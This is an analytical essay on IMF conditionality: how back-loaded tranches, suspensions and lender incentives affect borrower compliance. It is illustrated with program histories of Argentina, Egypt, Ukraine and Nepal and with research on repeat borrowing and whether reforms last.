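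### What a short suspension costs

In the small model, a stop in payments is permanent. If the provider resumes full payment after d stages, the borrower loses only the share 1 − δ^d of what it still had to gain, because the money is only delayed. The borrower then complies when c ≤ q(1 − δ^d)(b + δW).

Suppose each stage lasts six months, a borrower values money one stage away at 90 percent of its present value (δ = 0.9), and its remaining gains are worth 60. A six-month suspension costs it 10 percent of those gains, or 6, and a two-year suspension costs it about 34 percent, or 21. If compliance costs the usual 12, only the two-year suspension deters a breach, even when either suspension would be certain. The contrast is greater if, as in Stone's model, the ordinary country must still meet its original target before payments resume while the favoured one only has to show some improvement.

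### Why a lender may prefer to keep paying

A shareholder may want to protect an ally, but the IMF also has its own financial reason to keep paying a large debtor. Suppose a country owes it 40 and has missed a condition for the next tranche of 5. Suppose also that the country has a 25 percent chance of defaulting if the IMF refuses the tranche and a 5 percent chance if it pays. The IMF's expected loss is 10 if it refuses and 2.25 if it pays, so refusing costs it an extra 7.75. If the country owed only 4, refusing would cost about 0.55 extra.

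This pressure usually grows during a program, since each tranche adds to the debt and leaves the IMF less to withhold. At the end of April 2026, the IMF's outstanding loans and undrawn commitments under its ordinary lending totaled about SDR 144 billion, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026). Sri Lanka's whole loan equals less than 2 percent of that, so the loan's size gives the country little protection. Argentina, the IMF's largest debtor, is in a much stronger position.

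Stopping a loan can also harm other countries. If investors conclude that one government can't pay, they may pull their money out of similar countries, and banks that have lent to the borrower will want the IMF to keep lending. These risks are greatest in a large economy during a general crisis. The IMF may therefore be least willing to stop lending when a country's breach matters most to the rest of the world.

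Fear of political collapse has somewhat less support. Stone found no sign that African countries were less likely to suffer coup attempts when their programs were in good standing. But cabinet governments lasted at least four months longer when their programs were in good standing, and the best estimate was more than a year. Governments therefore have a strong reason to comply, but a foreign patron also has a reason to intervene when they don't.

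The economist Roland Vaubel argued in 1986 that enforcement is weak because the IMF lends to justify its budget and keep its clients. His account implies that shareholders want strict enforcement and would insist on it for the countries they care about most. Stone found that in Africa, enforcement was weaker for those countries. This suggests that Vaubel's explanation is incomplete, but it could still be partly right, because the staff and the shareholders could both prefer to keep lending, for different reasons.

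There is even less evidence about individual careers. When the former mission chief told Reinsberg and colleagues that staff lose little standing if a program fails, he was talking about programs that had already been agreed. If he is right, staff have little personal reason to push for stopping a program early, but one interview can't show how often this affects a decision.

### The IMF's reply

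The IMF calls equal treatment "uniformity of treatment", or even-handedness. The principle allows programs to differ, since a country that has lost its export income needs different conditions from one with a failing banking system. In its 2018 Review, which drew on surveys of people involved in the programs, the IMF reported that programs were generally seen as even-handed, though some respondents had concerns about conditions and loan sizes. The IMF attributed most differences in loan size to the rules of its lending facilities. It also thought it had sometimes varied programs too little, giving fragile and small states conditions that suited larger countries.

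The reply is reasonable for loan size, which Security Council membership didn't affect either. It is less convincing for conditions, because a country's economic needs don't change when it joins the Council. A survey of perceptions also can't show whether the IMF treats countries equally, because few respondents would know how long the Board had kept another country waiting, or what that country had done to get its payments restarted. The Review recommended publishing better data so that outsiders could compare programs, and some directors wanted the IMF's independent evaluators to look into even-handedness.

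Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques reached a less favourable conclusion in an April 2026 brief for Boston University, finding that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans, and on less stringent conditions. They gave more weight to research published since 2015, so their conclusion doesn't rest only on the studies of the 1990s. But their finding is about who gets loans and on what terms, and a country could get an easy program and still have its few conditions strictly enforced.

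Critics also accuse the IMF of enforcing some kinds of conditions more strictly than others. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026) records a panel in April 2026 at which a participant complained that the IMF insists that governments remove subsidies before it pays, but lets them miss social protection floors without consequence. The IMF's representative suggested that he raise this in the public consultation. Sri Lanka's program fits the complaint well. The government lost no payment for missing its floor on social support, but it had to act on fuel and electricity prices to get the next tranche. The IMF could answer that energy subsidies threatened the budget directly.

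Proposed remedies differ because people disagree about why enforcement fails. If IMF staff are too eager to lend, shareholders should supervise them more closely and set stricter rules. Stone thought shareholders were preventing enforcement, so he wanted a more independent IMF. The IMF's plan for following up an evaluation of its exceptionally large loans includes earlier and more regular informal consultation with Executive Directors. This could help the Board spot a failing program sooner, but if Stone is right, it would also give shareholders another chance to protect a friendly government.

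Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF strategy chief who approved the 2018 Review, argued in September 2026 that the remedy is timely decisions to stop programs. Stopping early harms the IMF less because the country owes it less, the IMF has fewer favourable reviews to disown, and more of the loan remains to be paid out, which gives the country more reason to come back. But stopping early does not remove a shareholder's interest in protecting an ally, so his remedy would probably work best for countries that no large shareholder wants to protect.

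### How likely the IMF is to withhold

No study here directly measures how often the IMF suspends payments after a breach. Stone cites IMF research which found that 70 percent of programs in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance at some point, and he takes this to mean that the IMF usually does suspend payments. But that figure counts programs interrupted at least once, and the share of breaches that led to an interruption could be much lower.

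The table shows what q would have to be if every program had the same number of breaches and each breach carried the same independent risk of a stop. For permanent stops, it uses the share of programs from 1980 to 2009 that never resumed, which was 36 percent.

| Breaches per program | Implied chance that a breach suspends payment | Implied chance that it ends payment for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
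| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

These figures are only a rough guide. Some programs stopped for reasons other than a breach, which makes the figures for permanent stops too high. Others had no breaches, which makes the figures too low for programs that did. The averages also combine small misses, which the Board routinely waives, with large ones that are far more likely to stop a program. The evidence supports only a rough range for the chance that a breach ends payment for good, plausibly about 0.1 to 0.35, with a lower figure for a close ally of a large shareholder and a higher one for a serious breach by a country without such ties.

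In the small model, equal tranches need 0.6 to secure compliance at the last stage, well above even the top of that range. The back-loaded schedule of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 needs only about 0.23, so it would work in the upper part of the range and fail in the lower part. Temporary suspensions add some deterrence to both schedules, but least for borrowers whose allies can shorten them.

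## Four programs followed from approval to outcome

The range of 0.1 to 0.35 for q comes from averages over hundreds of loans, which hide the order of events. The history of a single loan shows how much money the IMF had yet to pay out when the government missed a condition, how the IMF responded and what the government did next. Argentina, Egypt, Ukraine and Nepal are useful to compare because their loans differ greatly in size and in how much the IMF's large shareholders care about them.

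### Argentina: most of the money early, twice

In June 2018 the Board approved a three-year loan to Argentina of about $50 billion, the largest in the IMF's history, and paid $15 billion immediately. Investors kept selling the peso. In October the Board raised the total to about $57 billion and scheduled much of the money to be paid earlier. The government promised to balance its 2019 budget, not counting interest payments, and to stop the money supply from growing. By July 2019 the Board had completed four reviews and Argentina had drawn about $44 billion.

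The following month President Mauricio Macri lost a nationwide primary election by a wide margin. The peso collapsed, and his government imposed currency controls and postponed some debt payments. The IMF did not complete the fifth review, so it did not pay out a tranche of about $5.4 billion due in September. Macri's successor, Alberto Fernández, said he didn't want the rest of the loan, and his government cancelled the program in July 2020.

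In 2018, when the IMF had the most money left to withhold, it sped up the payments. By the time it stopped them, it had paid out more than three-quarters of the money. The government that stood to lose the rest was already leaving office, so the stop provides little evidence about whether the threat of withholding money deters a borrower from breaking the terms.

A new loan in March 2022 went largely towards repaying the old one. At the eighth review of the 2022 loan, under President Javier Milei, Argentina met all its targets, according to Central Banking's *IMF reaches staff-level agreement with Argentina on EFF*. In April 2025 the IMF approved another loan, of SDR 15.267 billion over four years (IMF 2025). It was worth about $20 billion at the time and about $21 billion a year later, so the shares in the table are based on SDRs.

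| Board decision | Payment | Share of loan paid | Main target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, April 2025 | $12 billion | 60% | None yet |
| First review, July 2025 | $2 billion | 70% | Reserves in mid-June |
| Second review, May 2026 | $1 billion | 75% | Reserves at the end of 2025 |
| Third review, expected in mid-December 2026 | $0.9 billion | About 79% | Budget balance in mid-2026 |

The first payment was large because Argentina was loosening its currency controls and letting the peso move within a band, and it needed dollars in hand in case savers rushed to buy them. But the schedule looks a lot like the small model's front-loaded one, under which the recipient complied only once. Argentina has missed an important target at every review so far. The IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025) includes the request for the first waiver,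 along with requests to change the payment dates and modify the targets. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, did not seem worried about the missed target, telling reporters, "With the IMF we have no problem," as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IMF clears path for $2bn Argentina disbursement despite reserve concerns* (2025).

The second miss was much larger, with reserves $10 billion below the floor at the end of 2025, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Savers had bought dollars heavily before the October midterm elections, and the central bank and the Treasury had sold reserves to meet the demand. The next tranche was worth about $1 billion. Even if missing the floor had been certain to end the loans for good, Argentina would have lost only about $6 billion, while a currency collapse during the campaign might have made the government lose the election.

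Argentina also had outside help. In October the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion currency swap, and the United States has the most votes on the IMF's Board. The swap was about three times the part of the IMF loan not yet paid out. Argentina drew $2.5 billion of it and repaid that amount in December with a similar line from another institution. In the small model, v is the value of such help after a stop.

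Argentina did better on the budget, at least at first, running a surplus before interest of 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 against a target of 1.3. Milei had made a balanced budget the centre of his policy, so the IMF was asking for something he wanted anyway. He was less convinced about reserves, and his officials cautioned IMF staff against assuming that low reserves caused the country's high borrowing costs.

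The government did change course on reserves. From January 2026 the central bank bought dollars every day, about $7.5 billion by early May. In April the IMF (2026) announced a staff-level agreement but said the review would go to the Board only once Argentina had completed some pending measures. This pressure may have helped. But the elections had gone well for Milei, the rush for dollars had ended, and Argentina needed larger reserves to borrow abroad again, so the central bank had its own reasons to buy.

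The Board waived the miss and lowered the target for June 2026, which Argentina then beat by about $4 billion (Aries Online, *El directorio del FMI tratará a mediados de diciembre un desembolso*). If staff had lowered the floor by the full shortfall, reserves would still have been about $6 billion below the original path.

This time Argentina missed the budget target, according to Infobae's *El directorio del FMI definirá a mediados de diciembre el desembolso* (2026). That counts against the idea that Milei would balance the budget whatever the IMF did, although a weakening economy probably cut tax revenue. IMF staff had lowered their forecast for 2026 growth from about 3.5 percent in May to 2.1 percent by October. In early December the Board had not yet decided whether to grant the waiver.

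Argentina is due to pay the IMF $7.8 billion in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *IMF agreement clears way for release of $900 million for Argentina*. After the third review, Argentina would have a little over $4 billion left to draw. If the program broke down then, the IMF could lose more in missed repayments than Argentina would lose in undisbursed tranches.

### Egypt: a year without reviews, then a larger loan

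The Board approved a 46-month loan of about $3 billion for Egypt on 16 December 2022, and Egypt received about $350 million of it immediately. The government promised a permanently flexible exchange rate and a smaller role for the state in the economy, including sales of state companies.

The pound fell at first, but from early 2023 the central bank held it at about 31 to the dollar while the black-market price of a dollar kept rising. The Board did not complete the first review, due in March 2023, or the second that autumn. Although the country badly needed dollars and the IMF was withholding nearly nine-tenths of the loan, the government held out for a year, through a presidential election in December.

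In late February 2024 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest $35 billion in Egypt, mainly to develop a stretch of the Mediterranean coast. On 6 March Egypt's central bank let the pound fall to about 50 to the dollar. The same day, the IMF announced that it would increase the loan to $8 billion, and at the end of the month its Board completed the first two reviews together.

The IMF had been refusing to pay since the previous spring, and the threat may have worked slowly, but the money on offer changed in early 2024. The Emirati deal gave Egypt enough dollars to float the pound without a panic. Outside money usually weakens a lender's leverage, but here it seems to have mattered more by lowering c, the cost of doing what the IMF asked. The war in Gaza had also cut Egypt's income from the Suez Canal and made other governments more anxious about the country's stability, which may also explain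 why the IMF was ready to lend more.

The larger loan raised the amount still to be paid out from about $2.65 billion to $7.65 billion, which gave the IMF much more to withhold if the government did not meet later conditions. But it also showed other borrowers that a government could refuse a condition for a year and end up with a bigger loan.

For a while the program ran smoothly. The IMF (2024) paid $820 million at the third review in July and reported that the foreign currency shortage was over. The fourth review followed in March 2025. At the same time the IMF approved a separate $1.3 billion loan, according to Daily Sabah's *IMF unlocks around $2.3B for Egypt after latest program reviews* (2026). The loan came from a fund for long-term risks such as climate change.

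Egypt, however, had made little progress in selling state companies. In July 2025 the IMF said that Egypt needed more time for measures on the state's role in the economy, and merged the fifth and sixth reviews. The two sides reached a staff-level agreement in December. A.Moneim (2025), in *IMF, Egypt reach staff-level agreement on 5th and 6th EFF reviews*, expected the Board to meet by early January, but the Board did not complete the reviews until late February 2026.

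Egypt then received about $2 billion. The abstract of the IMF's staff report, *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026), still describes the sales as stalled, and the report's title lists requests for a waiver, a longer program and new payment dates. In July the Board paid another $1.5 billion and again urged Egypt to proceed with selling state assets. Total payments under the two loans had reached $7.3 billion, according to Business Today Egypt's *IMF approves Egypt's seventh review, unlocks $1.77B in fresh financing* (2026). About $550 million came from the second loan, which leaves roughly $1.2 billion of the main loan still to be paid out. GDN Online reported in February that the program was due to end on 15 December 2026.

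The IMF delayed payment over both reforms but got only the currency float. A central bank can float a currency in a morning, while selling state companies takes years, needs willing buyers and threatens the income of people close to the government, including the army. The IMF had yet to pay out most of the enlarged loan when it postponed the fifth review, but Egypt suffered little beyond the delay.

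### Ukraine: a borrower the shareholders want to keep afloat

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine was an unreliable borrower. Kushnir reports in *Ukraine's $15 billion IMF loan program* that no Ukrainian program between 2008 and 2019 got past a third review, although the average program in those years planned for eight. The IMF therefore began in late 2022 with a monitoring program that involved no money. In March 2023, after Ukraine had built up a track record and its allies had promised more support, the Board approved a four-year, $15.6 billion loan with quarterly reviews.

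Kushnir, an IMF analyst writing in a personal capacity, found that Ukraine completed the first four reviews on time. It met 94 percent of its quantitative performance criteria and all of its structural benchmarks, and by the end of June 2024 it had drawn $7.6 billion. This record is better than the average in the 2018 Review, especially on reforms.

Stone's work on favoured borrowers would also predict the opposite, since few countries have had stronger backing from the IMF's main shareholders. The government's need for cash probably explains part of it. Ukraine was using its own taxes to pay for the war and foreign money to pay for much of its civilian budget, so even a short suspension of IMF payments would have hurt. It also wanted to join the European Union, which required many of the same reforms. And the IMF may have set conditions that a country at war could meet. Ukraine's record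 can't show which of these mattered most.

By mid-2025 the Board had completed eight reviews and paid out about $10.6 billion, but the war had lasted longer than the program assumed. That November IMF staff and Ukraine's government agreed on a replacement program. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 25/399* (2025), the Board would consider it once Ukraine had completed prior actions and donors had given adequate assurances, and the IMF would adjust the program at each review as the war required.

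On 26 February 2026 the IMF approved the new loan, worth SDR 5.9353 billion or about $8.1 billion, and cancelled the old one with about $5 billion undrawn (IMF, 2026). It paid $1.5 billion at once. The IMF's own money made up only 6 percent of an international package of $136.5 billion, but other lenders treat an IMF program as a sign that Ukraine's policies are sound. The IMF therefore had the most leverage just before approval, when it could delay the whole loan and perhaps some of the other money. By then it had accepted easier terms than those of November, according to *Ukraine secures $8.1 billion IMF lifeline as funding gaps loom* (Léry Moffat, 2026). Ukraine also had reason to doubt that the IMF would refuse the loan, because a refusal would have put at risk a package that the Board's largest members were themselves funding.

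By the first review, Ukraine had missed a benchmark on extending value-added tax to small entrepreneurs and met two others late. The Kyiv Post reported after the staff-level agreement in June that Ukraine planned to renegotiate the tax deadline. The review papers, the IMF's *Ukraine* (2026), also contain a request to waive one missed performance criterion and set aside others. The Board completed the review on 20 July and paid about $690 million, bringing the total to $2.2 billion, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine Will Receive an Additional $690 Million from the IMF*.

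The government did carry out other parts of the program. Babel's *The IMF mission begins review of the EFF loan program* reports that in October the president signed laws taxing small parcels from abroad and income from digital platforms, a few weeks before an IMF mission began work on the next two reviews. Ukraine met all its quantitative criteria for the end of September. Of six reforms due by the end of October, it had completed two on time and two late. The two still open concerned the independence of the energy regulator and changes to corporate tax rules.

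The mission ended in mid-November without an agreement, but *Ukraine nears $1.7 billion IMF funding tranche* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 3 December that one was close. The Board will also need new assurances from donors before it can pay. IMF staff put the uncovered financing gap for 2027 at $32–34 billion, according to *IMF sees major progress toward staff deal with Ukraine* (Interfax-Ukraine). The payment could therefore come late even if Ukraine did everything the IMF asked, so a late payment would be poor evidence that the IMF enforces its conditions strictly.

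### Nepal: all seven reviews, sixteen months late

Nepal's loan was much smaller. On 12 January 2022 the Board approved SDR 282.42 million over 38 months, under a concessional facility. Nepal's reserves were shrinking after a credit boom and the pandemic. The program was meant to rebuild them and strengthen bank supervision.

Nepal received SDR 78.5 million at approval and nothing more for almost 16 months. On 1 May 2023 the Board completed the first two reviews together, moved the payment dates and extended the program to January 2026. It then completed three more reviews, each with a payment of SDR 31–39 million. At the fourth review, in July 2024, the IMF (2024) said Nepal had made good progress "despite a challenging political environment".

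The IMF most clearly used the threat to withhold money at the sixth review. It wanted independent consultants to examine the loans of Nepal's banks because it suspected that the official figures understated bad loans. Staff and the government reached an agreement on 10 June 2025, but the IMF's *Nepal* (2025) lists further progress on this examination as a prior action. The Board did not complete the review until 1 October.

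Some of the delay may also have come from youth-led protests in September, which brought down the government, damaged public buildings and disrupted the economy. The Board still completed the review within weeks. The IMF (2025) paid SDR 31.4 million, which left Nepal with one tranche to come.

The IMF extended the program twice more before paying that tranche. In December the IMF (2025) moved the end of the program to May 2026, and in May the IMF (2026) moved it to July, each time to allow for the seventh review. The Board completed the review on 5 June 2026 and paid the last SDR 31.32 million, or about $42.9 million, according to Nepal News' *Nepal's Economy at a Crossroads* (2026). In all, extensions added 16 months to the program's original 38.

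The IMF's money can hardly explain why Nepal kept going with the program. By February 2026 Nepal had $22.1 billion in reserves, enough for more than a year of imports, and the last tranche was worth about as much as Nepalis working abroad send home in a day. The government may have wanted the reforms for their own sake, or it may have valued the IMF's approval because other lenders pay attention to it. It also faced pressure from outside the program to tighten financial supervision after an international body that sets rules against money laundering put Nepal on its watch list in February 2025.

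Nepal finished the program but not its most important banking reform. The consultants found that the banks' loans were weaker than official figures suggested. The central bank was due to send the banks its final report and directions by mid-July 2026, and the banks had until mid-August to submit plans for restoring their capital, both after the last IMF payment.

### When withholding got results

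The table shows the main test in each program and the share of the loan that the IMF had not yet paid out just before it. For loans that the IMF enlarged, the share is of the total agreed at that time.

| Review | Unpaid before it | Condition in trouble | What the IMF did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, first (due 2023) | 88% | Flexible currency | Withheld for a year | Egypt floated the pound |
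| Ukraine, first (2026) | 81% | Tax on small entrepreneurs | Paid | Ukraine sought more time |
| Egypt, fifth (due 2025) | 60% | Sale of state companies | Withheld for months, then paid | Sales remained slow |
| Argentina, second (2026) | 30% | Currency reserves | Waived the miss and paid | Reserves grew, from before the waiver |
| Nepal, sixth (2025) | 22% | Examination of bank loans | Waited for a prior action | Nepal took the step |
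| Argentina, fifth of the 2018 loan (2019) | 22% | The program as a whole | Stopped | A new government cancelled the loan |

Results near the top of the table are no better than those near the bottom, so the unpaid share did not decide the outcome. One reason is that a percentage of a loan is a crude measure of what a government stands to lose. Argentina's unpaid 30 percent was worth about $6 billion and Nepal's 22 percent less than $100 million, and each government had other sources of dollars.

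The type of condition seems to matter more. In both cases where a government did what the IMF was waiting for, the condition was a definite step that officials could take before the Board met. Sri Lanka's price increases before its merged reviews in May 2026 also fit this pattern. The IMF had less success with results that depended on markets, such as Argentina's reserves, and with reforms that needed years of work or a willing parliament. By the time anyone could measure Argentina's reserves, the dollars were gone, and withholding more dollars would have made the shortage worse.

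This explanation is a hypothesis, because it comes from the same few cases that it explains. Testing it would require a large sample of programs, including those that collapsed, with a record of which conditions each government could have met on its own before the review. The four histories also don't show what each government would have done without the threat, such as whether Egypt would have reformed if it had received the Emirati money but owed the IMF no reforms.

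The four cases also aren't evidence of how often any of this happens. Three of the countries are large or strategically important borrowers whose loans attract unusual attention, and Nepal was included because it completed its program. The number of waivers in these histories therefore can't be used to estimate how many a typical program receives.

*The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li, 2024) compares 38 very large loans, approved between 2002 and July 2023, with 73 of ordinary size. The programs with very large loans fell further short of their growth and budget forecasts and were less successful at attracting other money, though they began in worse conditions. In both groups, governments generally planned to make most of their budget adjustment late, when the IMF would have less of the loan left to withhold.

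## What happens after payments stop or the program ends

After the last tranche, the IMF has no money left to withhold, and in the small model its leverage falls to zero. In practice, the borrower still owes the IMF money and may need another loan, and investors may still care what the IMF thinks of the borrower's policies. The table shows what a government could lose through each of these ties if it reversed its reforms.

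| Tie | What the government could lose | When the tie ends | Whether reversing a reform is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Access to new IMF loans, if it falls behind | When it has repaid the debt | No, if it pays on time |
| Post-financing assessment | Some reputation, if staff are critical | When the debt falls below set thresholds | Slightly, if staff object |
| Prospect of another loan | Some or all of that loan | No fixed date | Only if the IMF holds it against the government |
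| Other lenders' confidence | Cheaper credit | No fixed date | Only if lenders notice and mind |

### Debt and monitoring

Repayment continues for years after the program ends. Under the Extended Fund Facility, a government repays each tranche in half-yearly instalments, from four and a half to ten years after receiving it. Sri Lanka received its first tranche in March 2023, so it starts repaying in September 2027, six months after its program is due to end.

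Governments almost always repay the IMF. By custom, other creditors let a country in default keep paying the IMF, and the IMF doesn't lend to governments that are behind on their debts to it. When Sri Lanka defaulted in 2022, it stopped paying bondholders and foreign governments but not the IMF. These practices protect the IMF's money but not the reforms it required, because a government can repeal those reforms and still pay on time. A government can also repay early to escape the IMF's influence, which was part of why Argentina repaid its whole balance in January 2006.

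The IMF monitors large debtors through post-financing assessments, in which staff review a country's policies and its ability to repay. According to the IMF's *2023 Post Financing Assessment* (2023), the Managing Director recommends one when a country has no program and owes more than twice its quota, SDR 1.5 billion in ordinary credit, or SDR 0.38 billion in concessional credit. Sri Lanka will owe nearly four times its quota if it draws its last tranche, so it should qualify when its program ends. The Managing Director can skip the assessment if a new program is likely within six months or the country's position is strong enough. On 1 October 2026 the IMF (2026) announced that its staff had finished an assessment mission to Cameroon.

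No payment depends on the result of an assessment. According to the IMF's *Post Financing Assessment (PFA)*, the assessment is meant to give early warning of policies or events that could endanger repayment. The IMF's Board based the two SDR thresholds on the losses the institution could absorb. A government with plenty of reserves could therefore drop an important reform without giving staff much reason for alarm. Monitoring has also been uneven. At the end of 2015, under an earlier version of the policy, countries subject to monitoring owed over 40 percent of the IMF's ordinary credit but under 5 percent of its concessional credit.

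Some governments ask for an IMF program without money. In May 2026 the IMF (2026) announced a staff-level agreement with Ghana on the final review of its loan and on a 36-month Policy Coordination Instrument, which has reviews but no financing. Under that instrument, the IMF can withhold only its approval. Losing that approval may matter to a government trying to win back investors, but a government that volunteers for more reviews has probably already decided to carry out the policies.

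### Most borrowers come back

A government that expects to borrow again has a reason to keep its record clean, and many governments should expect to. *Repeated Use of IMF-Supported Programs* (Iseringhausen, Nkusu and Wiranto, 2019) covers 890 ordinary loans to 138 countries, approved between 1952 and 2012. Another loan followed within three years in 78 percent of cases, and within five years in 82 percent. About 30 countries had more than ten of these loans.

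In the IMF's 2018 Review, about half of the ordinary programs had no successor. The Review's shorter two-year window explains some of the gap, and Iseringhausen and colleagues also found that repeat borrowing had become less common since 2000. Countries that return don't always need more money, since most of the successor programs in the Review were meant mainly to reassure others.

Countries were less likely to return to the IMF if their economies grew faster, if they started with more reserves and a stronger trade position, or if they had avoided successor programs before. Bureaucratic quality had one of the largest effects. In programs since 1990, one extra point on a 0-to-4 scale raised the chance of avoiding a successor program by about 12 percentage points. The size of the loan made no clear difference.

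These factors predict repeat borrowing only moderately well. The researchers used programs that ended before 1997 to predict the outcomes of 52 later ones and got 35 right, even though they used actual later growth instead of a forecast. On the day of the last payment, a government would have only a forecast, so it would find its own chances of borrowing again harder to judge.

### The dependency trap

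Governments may also return to the IMF because their last program broke down. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, by Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, argues that the fund helps cause these returns. The IMF's market-liberalizing conditions provoke opposition at home, and the program stops. Investors then lose confidence and charge the government more to borrow, which leaves it with few other lenders. The study covers 763 programs from 1980 to 2015, of which 512 were interrupted and 291 never resumed.

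The evidence for the first step, that more structural conditions make interruptions more likely, is fairly good. The estimated risk of an interruption was 40 percent for a program with no binding structural conditions in its first year and 89 percent for one with 43, the most in the data. Having 43 conditions is extreme, but the estimate uses the logarithm of the number of conditions, so the first few add the most risk. The coefficient implies that five conditions would raise the risk to about 67 percent. Conditions on privatizing state companies, freeing prices and reforming the public sector had the clearest links to interruptions, while numerical targets for budgets, money and exchange rates had none. Part of the case for causation relies on the same regional comparison as the team's earlier work and has the same weakness.

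For the second step, Reinsberg and colleagues used a 0-to-100 credit rating based on a survey of institutional investors. A permanent interruption was associated with a fall of about 1.8 points, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation. Temporary interruptions had no clear effect. The result held when the researchers controlled for growth and inflation, but investors could still have been reacting to the trouble that stopped the program rather than to the interruption itself.

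The evidence on borrowing costs is weaker. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that a permanent interruption raised governments' borrowing costs by about 3 percent. The figure seems to come from monthly data on 30 emerging economies, where the coefficient is 0.030. That coefficient covers both temporary and permanent interruptions, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. It also measures the effect on the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States, not on the whole cost of borrowing.

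The results table gives no unit for the spread. If the spread is in percentage points, an interruption adds 0.03 of a point, or $300,000 a year on $1 billion of new debt. If it is in logarithms, an interruption raises the spread by about 3 percent. A spread of 5 points would then become 5.15, which adds $1.5 million a year on the same debt. Both effects are far smaller than a rise of three percentage points, which would add $30 million a year. A separate test found that permanent interruptions widened spreads, but only briefly.

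The earlier research on investors that Reinsberg and colleagues summarize has mixed results. Edwards found that foreign investment in stocks and bonds fell after suspensions in 106 developing countries between 1979 and 1995. Bird and Rowlands found no significant effect on capital flows between 1977 and 1999.

The researchers inferred the last step, the return to the IMF, from earlier work that linked higher borrowing costs to later IMF loans. They didn't compare how often countries returned after broken and completed programs. Iseringhausen and colleagues come closest to that comparison. In their data since 1990, programs that ended early were about 12 percentage points more likely to have a successor, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and some of those governments had swapped one program for another. Slow growth and weak institutions may also lead countries both to break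 programs and to need new ones, without one causing the other.

If the trap is real, it helps the IMF because a government that breaks its program loses some of its investors' goodwill as well as the tranche. In the small model's schedule of equal tranches, with q at 0.5, an extra penalty from investors worth 4 would have been just enough to make the recipient comply at the last stage. But investors seem to overlook temporary interruptions, the kind the IMF can use without giving up on the program. And after the final review, the government has no later review to fail, so this particular warning to investors ends when the payments do.

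Stopping a program also doesn't produce the reform. The government loses the tranche, may pay more to borrow, and still hasn't privatized the company or ended the food subsidy. If it comes back in worse shape, Reinsberg and colleagues expect IMF staff to ask for more conditions than before, which makes another breakdown more likely. They advise the IMF to demand fewer structural reforms and be more accommodating, so that temporary interruptions don't become permanent. This would spare borrowers some harm, but it would also make the threat of a permanent stop less credible, and by their estimates investors punish permanent stops most clearly.

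### Whether reforms survive

A reform that a government has already carried out may last without any further threat. The best evidence on this concerns public sector pay, but it is not conclusive. In *International demands for austerity*, Rickard and Caraway used the conditions of IMF programs between 1980 and 2014 to study what happened when the IMF added a demand to cut public jobs or wages. The government's wage bill fell by about 0.6 percent of GDP in the short run, a tenth of the median wage bill, which was 6 percent of GDP. They found no significant lasting effect and concluded that governments restore the spending once the condition is gone.

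The short-run result is evidence that conditions change what governments do. Left-wing governments received 56 percent of the loans with these conditions, so it is unlikely that most of the conditions came from right-wing governments seeking an excuse for cuts they already wanted. If governments later reverse the cuts, that also suggests they never wanted them.

The long-run estimates are too imprecise to show a reversal. They range from a rise of 1.2 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent, depending on the control variables, with standard errors of 2.6 to 47. The calculation divides by a coefficient close to zero, so a small change in that coefficient changes the estimate greatly. The estimates are compatible with a cut that lasted, one that grew, or one that the government fully reversed.

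The data also can't show what governments do after a program ends. Rickard and Caraway included only years in which a country had a program, and they measured the effect of adding a condition but not of dropping one.

In two case histories, spending on public employees rose after the IMF dropped a condition. In 1993 the IMF asked Uganda to remove 65,000 people from the civil service, and the government fell 25,000 short. The next year the IMF made the demand a performance criterion and raised the total to 150,000, which Uganda met. The IMF then dropped the condition, and the wage bill rose by 37 percent between 1995 and 1996. Some of the increase may have been better pay for a smaller workforce, which would make the reversal only partial. In Bolivia the IMF added a public sector condition in 1996, and spending on public employees fell by 3.2 percent. The condition ended in 1999, and by 2002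 the wage bill was almost back to its original level.

Bolivia borrowed from the IMF without a break from 1986 to 2006, and Uganda was still in a program when its wage bill rose. Both governments backtracked on reforms while they still had later payments to lose, because those payments no longer depended on the reforms. A follow-on loan protects an old reform only if the provider keeps it among the loan's conditions, but that makes the list of conditions longer, and long lists are associated with program breakdowns.

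Other reforms are harder to undo. A government can rehire civil servants within a year, but taking back a company it has sold may mean years in court with the new owners. Reinsberg and colleagues cite research on Latin America and the post-communist countries to argue that governments seldom reverse structural reforms because doing so is difficult. They add that governments may resist adopting these reforms for the same reason. Privatization is among the hardest reforms to reverse and among the most likely to break a program.

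Egypt fits this pattern, since it soon reversed its first currency float and mostly avoided selling state companies. A provider may therefore have to choose between conditions that a recipient will meet but later abandon and conditions that would last but that the recipient may never meet.

### What a good record is worth after the last payment

Only the prospect of another loan could give the IMF leverage like that of an undrawn tranche. Suppose a government has received its last payment and could save 12 by reversing a reform. It has a 78 percent chance of borrowing again, the average from the 890 loans, and a new loan would be worth 40 to it, the same as the equal tranches in the small model when a stop is certain. If reversing the reform halves its chance of approval, its expected loss is 15.6, more than the 12 it would save, so it keeps the reform. But the new loan may be three years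 away, and if the government discounts the future by 10 percent every six months, the expected loss falls to about 8.3 and it reverses the reform.

The IMF might grant the loan anyway. Across the 763 programs in the data, borrowing countries averaged six programs each, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. Because so many programs were permanently interrupted, the IMF must often have lent again to governments whose last program had failed. It could make restoring the reform a prior action for the new loan, but the government would still have benefited from the years without the reform.

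None of these studies tracks reforms after the last payment and compares governments that expected to borrow again with those that didn't. That comparison would show whether the prospect of another loan keeps reforms in place. There is also little research on how often the IMF refuses or shrinks a new loan because a government undid an old reform, or on whether post-financing assessments change policy.

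Nepal's unfinished banking reform could be a small test of whether reforms continue after IMF payments stop. The country has enough reserves that another loan is unlikely soon, so if the central bank makes the banks restore their capital, it will probably do so for reasons other than the IMF's money.

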